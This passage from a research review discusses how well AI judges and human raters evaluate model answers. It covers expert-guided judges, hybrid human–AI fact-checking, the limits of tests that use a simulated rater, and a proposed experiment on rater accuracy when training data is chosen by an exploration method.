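AI judges can also depend on human expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared how well AI judges spotted bad sources. On the same kind of agreement scale as EngTrace, a judge built with expert guidance scored 0.79 against expert ratings, while two coding agents that wrote their own criteria scored 0.30 and 0.03, although this comparison was preliminary. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the AI judge's verdicts matched experts' preferences 65% of the time on questions near the experts' field, but only 57% on questions the experts had written about their own specialities. The samples were small, but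 judging an answer that goes beyond the best human work would require the specialist kind of judgment.

Using AI and human raters together can be better than using either alone. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving them the evidence raised it to 91.3%. This works only while the AI rater's confidence is lower on answers it is likely to get wrong and people judge those answers more accurately.

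### What simulated raters leave untested

None of the main exploration experiments collected labels from people. Asghari and colleagues made their simulated rater much larger than the model it judged, reasoning that people's choices may also be too complex for a small model to predict easily. This is a sensible way to test how fast a model learns someone's preferences.

The experiment with a simulated rater can't test whether raters recognise answers better than they could write them, because the simulated rater is more capable than the model being trained from the start. Someone training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a rater. The simulated rater's preferences also define what counts as a good answer, so it can't be wrong about which answer is better.

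Asghari and colleagues give only one example of exploration producing a better answer, a school maths problem. Someone who walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 would have covered 20 km more, and the question asks how far they actually walked. The model trained offline gave a muddled answer of 33.33 km, while the model trained with exploration gave the correct answer of 50 km. Anyone who can check this answer can also solve the problem, so the example doesn't show people recognising an answer they couldn't have written.

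Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing responses will become too hard for people, and suggest that a person could instead check a model's written reason for preferring one response. Such checks may be unreliable, because in Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict tended to accept its mistakes.

A better test would use problems whose answers the researchers know and the raters don't. The raters would label some pairs chosen by an exploration method and some at random, and the researchers would grade the trained models against the known answers. If raters were right 75% of the time on random pairs but only 60% on the chosen ones, each chosen pair would need about eight times as many votes to identify the better answer with the same confidence. That would cancel most of a tenfold saving in labels. If raters were right less than half the time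 on the chosen pairs, each new label would, on average, push the reward model towards the wrong answer.
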